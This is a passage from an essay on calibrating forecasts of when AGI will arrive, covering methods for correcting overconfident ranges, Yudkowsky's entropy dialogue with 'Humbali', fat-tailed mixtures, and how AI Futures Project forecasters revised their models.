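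Climate scientists use judgement to widen their forecasts. In *Future Global Climate*, part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report, Lee, Marotzke and colleagues by default call the range that contains the middle 90% of model results only "likely", which they interpret as the middle 66%. They do this because the spread between models leaves out some sources of uncertainty. For a normal distribution, relabelling the range this way amounts to assuming that the true spread is about 1.7 times the spread of the models.

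But Lee and colleagues do not apply this default to global temperature, the quantity they know most about. Under the highest-emissions scenario, the models' 90% range for warming by the end of the century was 2.7 to 5.7°C above the recent past. Widening it by a factor of 1.7 would give roughly 1.8 to 6.9°C. Instead, they combined the models with observations of past warming and separate evidence about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. The resulting 90% range, 2.4 to 4.8°C, is narrower and lower than the models' range. The fastest-warming models fit the other evidence poorly, which they could not have learned by multiplying the range by a fixed factor.

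Economists at the US Federal Reserve calculate the width of a forecast directly from past errors. Since 2007, the committee that sets interest rates has published its members' views on whether their forecasts are more or less uncertain than usual. As Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, "usual" means the average root mean squared error of various private and government forecasters over the previous twenty years. If future errors resemble past ones and are roughly normal, a band extending that far on either side of a forecast should contain the outcome about 68% of the time. Using that error as the standard deviation also gives the normal curve with the best expected log score. The method doesn't use anyone's stated confidence, so overconfidence can't narrow the band, but the method does require a long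 series of forecasts of the same quantities.

### Correcting each expert separately

A single factor widens every expert's ranges by the same proportion, on both sides of the median. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, instead fit three multipliers to each expert's record, one for the median and one each for the distances from the median to the low and high ends of the range. Their Bayesian method starts with almost no assumption about the multipliers and updates on how well different values would have predicted the expert's past results.

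They tested it on experts who had estimated how many trackable objects entered Earth orbit in each of 26 years. For one expert, 18 of the 26 true values fell outside his 90% intervals. According to the model, his medians were about 2.5 times too high. The lower part of his range needed to be about twice as long, and the upper part nearly eight times as long. For another year, he had estimated 712 objects, with a range from 572 to 865. The corrected forecast had a median of 335 and a range from 2 to 1,490.

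Simply widening the range would have kept the 712, although his record showed that he usually guessed too high. With enough data, the Bayesian method can distinguish a range that is too narrow from one that is in the wrong place.

Clemen and Lichtendahl also show how to correct the forecasts of someone with no track record. They treat the seven experts in the study as a sample from a larger population and assume that a newcomer belongs to it. If the newcomer gives a median of 450 and a range from 400 to 500, the corrected median is 417 and the range runs from 38 to 1,202. The range becomes almost twelve times as wide because of other people's mistakes. That may be reasonable for another expert on space debris who answers the same sort of question, but it is harder to say which population an AGI forecaster belongs to.

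Clemen and Lichtendahl quote an old objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. If an expert suspects that you are adjusting his judgements, he may start adjusting them in advance, and you are both on "the escalator to perdition". They admit they have no strong reply, but believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

Savage's problem matters in practice for AI forecasts. Members of the AI Futures Project already add uncertainty to their model's output before they publish their final views. A reader who has heard that experts are overconfident may then widen the published range again. If the forecasters and the reader each widen the range by a factor of 2.44, it ends up almost six times as wide as the original. Shlyakhter recommends first estimating the uncertainty by standard methods, then applying the factor and stating it clearly so that others can undo it. The commenter on *an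 idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* also thinks the first estimate should be unadjusted.

### What record should AGI forecasters use?

Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, wrote that their method would work in any field "where a history of forecasting is available". AGI forecasters have no such history, so they must take a widening factor from elsewhere. The invented forecast changes greatly depending on which source they use.

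| Source of the correction | Factor for a 90% interval | Corrected interval (originally 16 months to 12 years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's one-year survey | 1.06 | 15 months to 13 years |
| Climate models, as read by Lee and colleagues | 1.7 | 7 months to 27 years |
| Physical measurements, from Shlyakhter | 1.9 | 6 months to about 30 years |
| General-knowledge ranges that are right half the time | 2.44 | 3 months to 58 years |
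| Population and energy projections, from Shlyakhter | 3.7 | 3 weeks to about 240 years |

All the intervals in the table use the logarithmic scale and keep the median at 4 years.

AI Digest's survey is the closest match in subject, but it asked about the following year. A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI is improving or how far it still has to go. A one-year question about a benchmark mainly tests the first, because the benchmark defines the target, such as the share of software problems solved. Nobody knows which test scores would amount to AGI, so someone who predicts benchmarks very well might still be wrong about AGI by decades.

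Some evidence suggests that overconfidence doesn't depend much on how far ahead people are looking. Shlyakhter compared energy projections for 1990 that the US government had made three, five and seven years in advance. The later projections had somewhat smaller errors but also narrower ranges, so the errors were about equally large relative to the ranges. He found a similar pattern in measurements of the neutron's lifetime, which became more accurate over the years, but physicists reduced their stated errors just as quickly and were surprised as often as before. If AI forecasters behave the same way, better evidence will improve their medians without making their intervals more reliable. But seven years is short compared with the horizons of many AGI forecasts, and the energy projections were all for 1990.

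Old forecasts of when AI would reach other milestones might provide a better record, because they are also about dates. The record would have to include milestones that have not happened yet. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster in 2016 had given each of ten milestones a median date of 2036. Any that arrived by 2026 would have come at least ten years before her median, and a researcher who looked only at those would conclude that she was far too pessimistic about the pace of AI. Including the others would show that most of her forecasts were still undecided.

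Shlyakhter also had no record of past forecasts to check when he looked at the risk of extreme sea-level rise, so he borrowed the factor from physical measurements and called it a lower estimate of the unsuspected uncertainty. Applying it raised the estimated probability of a rise of more than 150 centimetres by 2050 to 1.8%, about 3,400 times the original figure. He thought policy should rely on the higher number.

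An AGI forecaster could reason the same way, but her lower estimate would depend on which record she thought most relevant. The one-year survey would leave her forecast almost unchanged, while physical measurements would move its late end from 12 years to about 30. Energy and population projections, which like AGI forecasts involve long horizons and human decisions, would justify a much larger correction. If she publishes her original interval along with the factor and its source, readers who disagree with her choice of record can substitute another.

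## Does widening an AGI forecast push it toward ignorance?

A forecaster who widens her range because she has been wrong before might still be wrong afterwards. If doubt justifies making the range 2.44 times as wide, it seems to justify widening it again. She might have no reason to stop until she reaches an ignorance prior, the forecast she would make if she knew almost nothing about AI. Some people see that as a reason not to start, while others think a modest forecaster should widen her range at least part of the way towards that prior.

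Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks the second view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It is an imaginary dialogue, mostly about attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. His main target is Bio Anchors, a report Ajeya Cotra wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One character defends that report, and another makes the argument about humility.

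### Humbali's argument

Chris Humbali presents himself as a champion of calibration and intellectual humility, and he mostly contributes by asking "what if you're wrong?" Late in the dialogue he turns this into a mathematical argument about entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If a forecaster gives each future year a probability *p*, the entropy of her forecast is

−Σ *p* ln *p*,

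where the sum runs over all the years. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the next 10 years has an entropy of 2.3. If she spreads it evenly over the next 100 years, the entropy rises to 4.6, and her median moves from 5 years away to 50.

Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050, roughly the median in Cotra's report. Humbali points out that an earlier forecast has to put more probability on each year, so it has lower entropy. He concludes that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be mistaken, Yudkowsky should move toward maximum entropy, and therefore toward later dates.

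Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. He asks Humbali about a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now, which someone might reach by guessing that humans, after at least 50,000 years without building AGI, are about halfway there. Humbali agrees that this forecast has higher entropy, and even thinks it is too unconfident. But a median that distant implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. Humbali concedes that anyone who told him this would sound overconfident.

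The 50,000-year forecast spreads its probability over many possible arrival years for AGI and gives very little to the near future. Entropy measured in years captures only the spread, but people who prepare for AGI care much more about how likely it is to arrive soon.

Humbali then retreats to a forecast with a median of about 30 years, spread over the next century. He thinks a wider forecast would sound overconfident because it would imply that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and a narrower one because it would imply that AGI probably will. He could use the same reasoning to defend any median he started with.

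Thirty years is a suspicious number. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", a half-serious generalisation from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. One commenter on the dialogue found a median of about 35 years ahead in a collection of past forecasts since 1994. If people treat thirty years as the humble answer no matter when they are asked, a forecaster who keeps moving toward it will predict a date for AGI that gets a year later every year.

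(Yudkowsky does not accuse Open Philanthropy of arguing like Humbali. He says he had recently met someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he would not move his dates toward the foundation's.)

### Ignorance has no single shape

There is no single most ignorant forecast, though Humbali assumes there is and that doubt should pull everyone toward it. The researcher David Dalrymple explains that entropy, the measure of ignorance here, depends on a choice of scale, called a base measure, which fixes what counts as spreading probability evenly. Sometimes the situation settles that choice. Swapping the labels on a shuffled deck of cards changes nothing about our position, so every order should be equally likely. But we have no similar reason to treat all the coming years alike, because reversing their order would change our position a great deal.

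Time also has no upper limit. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over 1,000 years can always get more entropy by spreading it over 10,000, so no forecast has the maximum entropy. She can impose a limit, but then the maximum-entropy forecast depends largely on the limit she chose.

Two obvious ways to represent ignorance about when AGI will arrive give very different results. One treats every year between now and 1,000 years from now as equally likely. The other treats every doubling of the waiting time as equally likely, so AGI is as likely to take between one and two years as between 100 and 200. This second distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale, and it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one because there are infinitely many doublings between zero and one year.

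| Forecast | Median wait | Chance within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over years, 0 to 1,000 years | 500 years | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Even over years, 0 to 100 years | 50 years | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Even over doublings, 1 year to 1,000 years | 32 years | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Even over doublings, 1 month to 1,000 years | 9 years | 26% | 51% | 75% |
| Even over doublings, 1 day to 1,000 years | 20 months | 46% | 64% | 82% |

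Any of the five forecasts could represent knowing nothing about when AGI will arrive. Yet even with the same upper limit of 1,000 years, the median can be 500 years or 20 months. Changing the lower limit from a month to a day hardly seems like a claim about AI, but it raises the chance of AGI within a year from 26% to 46%.

The same problem arises if the forecaster is ignorant about something other than the date. In his review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander (2022) notes that her estimates of the computation needed to train a human-level AI differed by seventeen orders of magnitude. The lowest, about 10²⁴ operations, was based on what a human brain computes during childhood. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution.

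Suppose a forecaster knows only that the true number lies in between, and that the effective computation available to developers grows 3.6-fold a year, as under Cotra's assumptions. Each factor of ten then takes about 1.8 years. If she considers every factor of ten equally likely, AGI is equally likely at any time in a period of about 31 years. But if she considers every number of operations equally likely, she gives a 90% probability to numbers above 10⁴⁰, because 90% of the possible numbers are that large. She is then 90% sure that AGI will arrive in the last 1.8 years of the period, which is a more precise forecast than any AI company's chief executive has, although she claims to know only the limits of the requirement.

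Dalrymple thinks Humbali makes two mistakes. Humbali first treats entropy in years as an absolute measure of uncertainty. Then, when this leads to an absurd conclusion, he treats his own 30-year forecast as the standard for judging everyone else's confidence. The second position can be made consistent, but it no longer has any mathematical authority.

### Does more doubt mean later dates?

Humbali's link between doubt and delay comes from measuring entropy in years. For a lognormal forecast, that entropy is the logarithm of the median, plus the logarithm of the spread on the logarithmic scale, plus a constant. Doubling the median therefore adds as much entropy as doubling the spread, so expecting AGI later with the same spread counts as being less certain.

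The invented forecaster has a median of 4 years and a 90% interval from 16 months to 12 years. A second forecaster has a median of 40 years and is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between about 36 and 45 years from now. Their forecasts have the same entropy when time is measured in years, but most people would call the second forecaster wildly overconfident. On the logarithmic scale, her spread is only a tenth of the first forecaster's. Entropy on that scale doesn't depend on the median, so a forecast doesn't count as more uncertain just because it puts AGI later.

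Even when we measure entropy in years, a forecaster can raise it and expect AGI sooner. If the invented forecaster moves her median from 4 years to 3 and doubles her spread, her interval runs from 4 months to 27 years and her forecast's entropy rises. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue similarly pointed out that moving some probability in Cotra's report from the peak around 2050 to the next few years would have raised the entropy and made AGI look closer.

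A forecaster can also choose the maximum-entropy distribution that meets some constraint. The invented forecast has an average waiting time of 5 years, and the forecast with that average and the most entropy in years is the exponential distribution. In it, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year stays the same for as long as AGI has not arrived. Switching to it would move her median earlier, to 3.5 years, and raise her chance of AGI within a year from 2% to 18%. If she instead fixes the median and the spread on the logarithmic scale, the maximum-entropy forecast on that scale is the lognormal she already has, so Humbali's advice would not change it.

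Humbali also treats a less confident forecast as closer to Open Philanthropy's. But a forecaster can become less sure without agreeing more with anyone else. Doubling the spread of the invented forecast raises the chance that AGI takes more than 30 years from 0.1% to about 7%, which a colleague who expects AGI in 30 years would see as progress. It also raises the chance of AGI within a year from 2% to 15%, which he would see as worse. The forecaster may have good reason to move toward her colleague's dates if he knows things she doesn't, but that reason would apply just as well if his forecast were narrower than hers.

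### Calculating a forecast from almost nothing

Some people have tried to build a low-information forecast on purpose, instead of assuming they know what one looks like. Tom Davidson's work on "semi-informative priors" (2021) is an explicit attempt. The simplest calculation of this general kind uses a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance of arriving every year, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance seemed equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

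1/(*n* + 2),

and the median wait is another *n* + 1 years.

Researchers held the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name in 1956. If we count 70 years of failure since then, the rule gives a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next year and a median wait of 71 years. If we start counting 50,000 years ago instead, it gives a median wait of another 50,000 years and only about a 2% chance of AGI within the next 1,000. Yudkowsky's absurd example and a fairly ordinary-looking forecast therefore come from the same formula with different starting dates. Choosing 1956 uses some information, because it assumes that people could not have built AGI before they were trying to.

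The rule also implies that in 1956 the chance of success in the first year was 50%. If a forecaster thinks this is too high and starts with 1 in 100 instead, the median wait becomes 169 years, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls from about 12% to under 6%. But she needs a reason for choosing 1 in 100, which might come from how often scientists achieve other ambitious goals, so she is no longer forecasting from ignorance.

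The forecaster also doesn't have to count attempts in years. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, argues that forecasts based on inputs should use computation, labour and time together, but emphasise computation, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. If each operation counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule puts the median at the point when the total computation ever used has doubled. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes between six and seven months, whereas counting in years gave a median of 71 years. Nobody should believe either number on this basis alone, and a forecaster who wants something in between can count each tenfold increase in computation as an attempt.

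Counting years also moves the median date later even when AI is improving quickly. Each year without AGI adds a year to the median wait, so the median date moves two years later. It was 2087 in 2021 and is 2097 in 2026. Over the same five years, most forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Astral Codex Ten describes a range of views from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates held mainly by people who expect current methods to fail. Better AI systems don't change the rule's forecast because the only fact about AI it uses is that AGI has not arrived yet.

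### What kind of mistake might she have made?

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky asks his readers whether Humbali is right. The commenter who answers in the most detail says no, then considers how a forecaster could have gone wrong: by misreading the evidence, miscalculating how strongly it supported one hypothesis over another, or failing to think of the right hypothesis.

If she misread some evidence, she should undo whatever change she made because of it, which may widen or narrow her forecast. The commenter gives the example of someone who thinks he has seen an object defy gravity, and so becomes much less sure what will happen when he drops his phone. If he discovers that he was mistaken, he should go back to confidently predicting that it will fall. Similarly, an AGI forecaster might widen her range because a new model did badly on a test. If she then learns that the testers set it up incorrectly,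 she should become more confident and narrow her range again.

If she miscalculated, the right correction depends on which calculations were wrong. For example, she may always treat product demonstrations as stronger evidence of rapid progress than they are, in which case she should give them less weight, which moves her dates later. If she doesn't know the direction of her errors, she might instead treat all evidence as weaker than it looks. This would pull her back toward what she believed before she saw the evidence, but the commenter stresses that those earlier beliefs should favour simple explanations and should not be a maximum-entropy distribution.

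A forecaster who started with maximum entropy over every possible history of AI, treating each as equally likely, would be unable to learn from a decade of steadily rising test scores. Coin tosses are a simpler example. Suppose someone thinks every sequence of 101 tosses is equally likely, and then sees 100 heads in a row. Two sequences remain possible, one ending in heads and one in tails, and she still thinks they are equally likely, so she has learned nothing about the coin. To learn, she has to begin with more belief in simple patterns, such as a coin that always lands heads, than in any particular irregular sequence.

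The commenter thinks that in practice the mistake is nearly always a missing hypothesis. People can't consider every way the future might go, and often something happens that they never thought of. This does justify widening the range to make room for surprises, but a forecaster can often predict something about the surprises even if she can't describe them individually. For example, if she expects researchers to discover cheaper ways of training AI, she should add more probability to early dates than to late ones, even if she doesn't know what those methods will be. If she is more worried about unforeseen obstacles, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, she should add more to late dates.

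This seems a better guide than entropy, but it is harder to apply. She hasn't thought of the missing hypothesis, so she can only guess at its general character, and she could guess wrong. Two forecasters could follow the commenter's advice carefully and widen in opposite directions. They would at least be disagreeing about AI, and each could try to show the other which surprises are more likely.

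### A wide range around a bad estimate

Before turning to entropy, Humbali makes a more familiar argument for humility. An earlier character estimates that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce human intelligence, and proposes that AGI would need the same amount. Humbali says that an unknown error is equally likely in either direction, so they should widen the interval and keep 10⁴³ as the median.

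Yudkowsky objects that an estimate based on repeating evolution was always more likely to be too high than too low. He sees repeating evolution as a method for people who had no idea how to design a mind, and thinks researchers were bound to find one that needed less compute as they learned more. He also thinks the estimate was irrelevant to when AGI would arrive. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should expect AGI to arrive when computers can use 20 watts. Widening that figure to a range from 2 to 200 wouldn't make it relevant.

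The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy protests that its report gives very wide intervals, and it does. Alexander gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution) by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky answers that combining several wide guesses about the wrong quantity still produces nonsense, though one of them may be right by coincidence if they are spread widely enough.

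Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied to the dialogue that he saw the report as a tool for informing a forecast, not as a way to produce a complete one. On that view, the report's range describes the uncertainty within one method. Anyone who uses the range still has to allow for the chance that the method is misleading, and widening the range wouldn't show when AGI would arrive in that case.

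Later events partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, which is the kind of one-sided error Yudkowsky predicted. But he also suspected that if developers scaled up the GPT design, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra's report with getting the importance of scale right and says most challenges to its assumptions failed. Developers have added other training methods since 2021, so the progress since then is not a clean test of Yudkowsky's suspicion. Still, he seems to have been more accurate about timing than about how AI would advance, and his general scepticism about forecasts did not help him identify which of his own beliefs to doubt.

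Stretching a forecast around a fixed median doesn't lead to ignorance, however wide it gets. If the invented forecaster makes her range ten times as wide on the logarithmic scale, she gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving within a month and a 20% chance of taking more than 1,000 years. But she still thinks it is as likely to arrive within four years as after. A person who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to pick four years. Extreme widening therefore discards nearly everything she knew about the date except the median, which may have been the part that most needed checking.

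### General doubt and measured error

Several commenters argued that Humbali's question should not change a forecast. A probability distribution already expresses uncertainty, and a forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of taking more than 12 years has already considered that she might be wrong about the other 95%. If she then widens her forecast for the same reason, she counts her doubt twice.

That would be a good answer if people's distributions accurately expressed their uncertainty, but often they don't. The commenters describe what a probability distribution is supposed to mean, and a forecaster with a poor record has evidence that hers doesn't mean that. Unlike Humbali's question, learning her hit rate gives her new information.

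A forecaster who has measured her error rate also knows when to stop widening. Once her corrected 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, she has no further reason to widen them. General doubt has no such limit because, as Yudkowsky observes, someone who has found and corrected a likely error can still be asked what happens if she's wrong, and the question will sound just as forceful as before.

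A forecaster who recalibrates still has to choose a scale, but the sizes of her past errors can help her choose one. Humbali has no past errors to look at, so he can only go by what seems natural to him.

The distinction between correcting for measured error and widening out of modesty is harder to draw for AGI, because a forecaster has to take her error rate from other forecasts. If she can explain why her forecast is likely to fail in the same way as energy projections did, she is still correcting for measured error. If she picks energy projections because they justify the widest range and a wide range seems modest, she is doing what Humbali does, even though she can cite an error rate.

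Yudkowsky tells Humbali that he moves his dates a little later because things have seemed to happen more slowly than he estimates by eye. For example, he once had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He is adjusting for a tendency he noticed to guess too early, not moving toward 2050 or anyone else's median.

If the invented forecaster had the same habit and usually underestimated waiting times by a fifth, she would correct for it by multiplying all her estimates by 1.25. Her median would move from 4 years to 5, and her interval would run from 20 months to 15 years, which is exactly as wide as before on the logarithmic scale. Humbali might welcome the later dates, but she would be no less confident than before.

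A correction like this works only if future errors are in the same direction as past ones. Since 2021, many forecasters have had to move their dates earlier, and anyone who had copied Yudkowsky's adjustment without having his track record would probably have made their forecast worse.

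## Is it better to lengthen the tails than to stretch the whole range?

A forecaster may think that her picture of AI progress is probably about right but could be badly wrong. Stretching the whole range doesn't fit that view well, because it takes probability away from the dates she still considers most likely. She could instead leave most of the forecast unchanged and give it fat tails, which shrink so slowly that extreme dates keep a noticeable probability.

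### Where fat tails come from

Averaging bell curves of different widths produces fat tails. The forecaster whose median for AGI is 4 years has a 90% interval from 16 months to 12 years. Suppose she thinks her spread is equally likely to be right or 2.44 times too small, the factor that fits people whose 90% intervals contain the true answer half the time. Her forecast should then be the average of the curves with these two spreads.

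The best single bell curve for those odds is about 1.86 times as wide as her original. It gives a 42% chance of AGI between 2 and 8 years from now and a 0.5% chance of a wait of more than 100 years. The average gives 52% and 1.2%. It is higher in both ranges because its narrow curve adds probability near the centre and its wide curve supplies nearly all of the tails.

In practice she would consider a whole range of spreads rather than two. If she describes her uncertainty about the spread in a mathematically convenient way (a gamma distribution for one divided by the variance), the average of all the normal curves is a Student-t distribution. Its height at a distance *x* from the centre is proportional to

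(1 + *x*²/(*νs*²))^(−(*ν*+1)/2).

Here *s* sets the width, and *ν*, the "degrees of freedom", reflects how sure she is of that width. A very large *ν* gives the normal curve, and *ν* = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. When *ν* is 5, doubling an already large distance from the centre divides the curve's height by about 64. On a normal curve, going from four standard deviations to eight divides the height by about 26 billion.

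The degrees of freedom can come from a track record. Suppose the forecaster has measured five past errors on the logarithmic scale, and their typical size matches her current spread. If she had no earlier opinion about the spread and knows that her errors are centred on zero, *ν* is 5. Her 90% interval then ends only slightly later, at 15 years instead of 12, but her 99% interval ends at 59 years instead of 22. With 20 past errors, the 99% interval would end at 27 years. This adjustment allows for how short her record is, so it shrinks as the record grows. If the record also shows that her ranges are too narrow, she has to correct for that separately.

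The Student-t distribution lengthens both tails. For a forecaster with five past errors to go on, it raises the chance of AGI within a year from 2% to about 5%, and the chance of a wait beyond 25 years from 0.3% to 2%. Not knowing how large her errors are gives her no reason to expect them in one direction, so she needs a different argument to lengthen only the late tail.

### Three versions of the same forecast

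The table compares her original forecast with two ways of widening it. One stretches the whole range by a factor of 2.44 on the logarithmic scale. The other is the mixture that gives 20% of the weight to a vague forecast with a median of 20 years.

| Version | AGI within 1 year | Between 2 and 8 years | Beyond 25 years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 70% | 0.3% | 16 months to 12 years |
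| Stretched by 2.44 | 20% | 33% | 13% | 3 months to 58 years |
| 80% original, 20% vague | 2% | 60% | 9% | 17 months to 51 years |

The late ends of the two widened intervals are only seven years apart, but the forecasts differ greatly elsewhere. Stretching makes AGI within a year ten times as likely, at 20%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI, only that people like her give ranges that are too narrow. The 20% may well be right if her own record contains as many early surprises as late ones, but her record doesn't support it if nearly all her surprises were late.

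Mixing can't lower her log score by more than 0.22, the logarithm of 1/0.8, because the original forecast keeps 80% of the weight and every outcome therefore keeps at least 80% of its earlier probability. Stretching lowers her score by 0.89 if AGI arrives in exactly 4 years. If it takes 40 years, the mixture gives that date about 33 times as much probability as the original did, and the stretched forecast gives it nearly 60 times as much. Mixing therefore provides most of the protection against a late surprise for a small loss in score. But if AGI arrives in six months, the mixture gives that date only 1.2 times as much probability as the original did, while the stretched forecast gives it 23 times as much.

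The weights in the mixture also change as time passes. If eight years go by without AGI, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the vague forecast from 20% to about 55%, because most of the dates in the original forecast have passed and most of those in the vague one have not. After 12 years without AGI, the weight is about 76%. A forecaster who mixes the two can therefore be fairly confident now and still have a reasonable forecast if her favoured dates pass.

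### How much weight, and on which dates?

The 20% weight is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. A weight of 30% would give the same 13% chance beyond 25 years as the stretched forecast, while still leaving 55% between 2 and 8 years. The answer also depends on the shape of the vague part. If its median were 100 years instead of 20, the original 20% weight would put 17% beyond 25 years.

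One way to choose the weight is to look at how often models in comparable fields fail outright. Shlyakhter excluded about a quarter of the energy projections he studied because they had missed so badly. If models of AGI fail that often, a weight of 20 or 25% is reasonable. But energy projections are only one possible comparison, and the failure rate doesn't show which dates should get that weight.

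A forecaster can also build the broad part from specific hypotheses. Lifland described an example in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on the time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The forecasters extrapolate it to the point where AI could take over all of a leading company's coding. In their first model, Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same amount of additional input. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which successive doublings get easier, and 10% to doublings that get harder. He expected superexponential growth but saw little empirical support for it, and other people disagreed.

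These hypotheses lead to different dates, so readers can examine the shape of the mixture. AI Futures Project reports that, in the group's later model, assuming purely exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, even exponential growth reached it in 2030. A critic could therefore argue for more weight on the 2034 case, which is harder to do with a lognormal that stands for everything the forecaster hasn't thought of. The weights are still judgements, though, and Lifland moved 90% of the weight to superexponential growth in the later model.

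There are good reasons to lengthen the late tail in particular. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computation and their research staff at the present rate for many years. If AGI hasn't arrived before that growth slows, further progress will take longer, so a small error in estimating how much progress is needed could cause a large error in the predicted date. Long extrapolations are also less reliable than short ones. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has, and its forecasters accept that their model is more likely to diverge from reality the further ahead they run it.

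Politics is another reason to include a broad component. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who forecast AI well mostly did so by extrapolating technical trends, and that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* got most of its technical predictions right and most of its political and cultural ones wrong. Wars, laws and recessions can delay AGI by years, and governments can also speed it up. Some forecasts deliberately exclude such causes. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a reader who wants to estimate the actual date has to account for that possibility separately.

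The near tail may need a broad part as well. AI systems might speed up AI research much sooner than expected, or a company might already have methods that outsiders don't know about. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

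Todd's results concern short-term progress during a period when AI advanced quickly, so they don't prove that AGI forecasts predict dates that are too late. But they make it hard to defend a mixture that allows only for surprising delays. The invented forecaster could split her 20%, keeping 10% on the vague forecast and moving 10% to one with a median of 1 year and a 90% interval from 3 months to 4 years. Together, these two additions raise the chance of AGI within a year from 2% to 7%, and beyond 25 years from 0.3% to 5%. She still has 60% between 2 and 8 years, and her median barely changes, to 3.9 years. This protects her against surprises on both sides while taking much less probability from the middle of her forecast than stretching would, provided she can explain what might make AGI come so soon.

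### How two forecasters adjusted their models

Lifland and Kokotajlo have adjusted their models' output several times and published enough detail to show which parts of the forecast they moved. In April 2025 their main milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers even if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and 30 times faster. The model's median was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or leave out important factors.

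He was right about the model. He told AXRP that outside critics, including Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had pointed out problems that led him to change it. AI Futures Project replaced it altogether in December 2025. With every setting at its median, one version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and also had a bug. The group attributes about one year each to slower growth in computation and staff, to the computation that experiments require, and to revised estimates of the settings.

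Under the new model, the superhuman coder had only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median. Eight months earlier, the same group had put that chance at 50%, and the estimate fell mainly because the group changed the model's structure. A forecaster who varies only a model's settings will usually miss this kind of uncertainty, which is a better reason to include a broad component than any general appeal to humility.

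Lifland was glad he had pushed the earlier date back, and he adjusted the new model's output toward later dates too. For automated coding, a somewhat easier milestone, his 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085. Roughly half of that shift came from expecting everything to take longer, and the rest came from extra width. His median wait grew from about 5 years to 6.5, and multiplying every wait by the same proportion would have moved the 90th percentile to about 2073.

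His final forecast was lopsided even on the logarithmic scale. The wait until his 10th percentile, mid-2027, was about a quarter as long as the median wait, while the wait until his 90th percentile was about nine times as long. The forecast's shape is closer to that of the invented mixture than to that of the stretched forecast.

He did not treat later dates as the cautious choice for every question. For the time between automated coding and superintelligence, he thought unknown mistakes in the model were a reason to expect slower progress, but he gave more weight to a possibility the model left out, that AI would automate hardware research and the wider economy. So he raised the chance of completing that step within three years from 43% to 60%. According to AI Futures Project, by January 2026 his median for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median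 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was about a year and a half earlier.

(Long tails also make such medians awkward to compare. Lifland's medians for those two milestones were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. When late tails are long, the median of a total is later than the sum of the medians, so lengthening the tail of one step can delay the median of everything that follows.)

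Kokotajlo's adjustment in December was more like a stretch around the model's median. He left the median alone partly because his reasons for moving it cancelled out. Caution and doubts about the time-horizon trend favored later dates, while his intuition and some private information favored earlier ones. He also wrote that he expected his next update to be toward somewhat shorter timelines. A forecaster who expects new evidence to move her dates earlier on average should move them now, though she can consistently think a small move earlier is likely if she also sees a smaller chance of a large move later. If Kokotajlo expected to move earlier on average, he had a reason to shift his forecast, but he widened it instead.

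### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts soon moved again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%. So *AI 2027* had predicted too much progress over the same period in which Todd found that most other forecasters had predicted too little. A widening rule that assumed all forecasters err in the same direction, whether too early or too late, would have made some of these forecasts worse.

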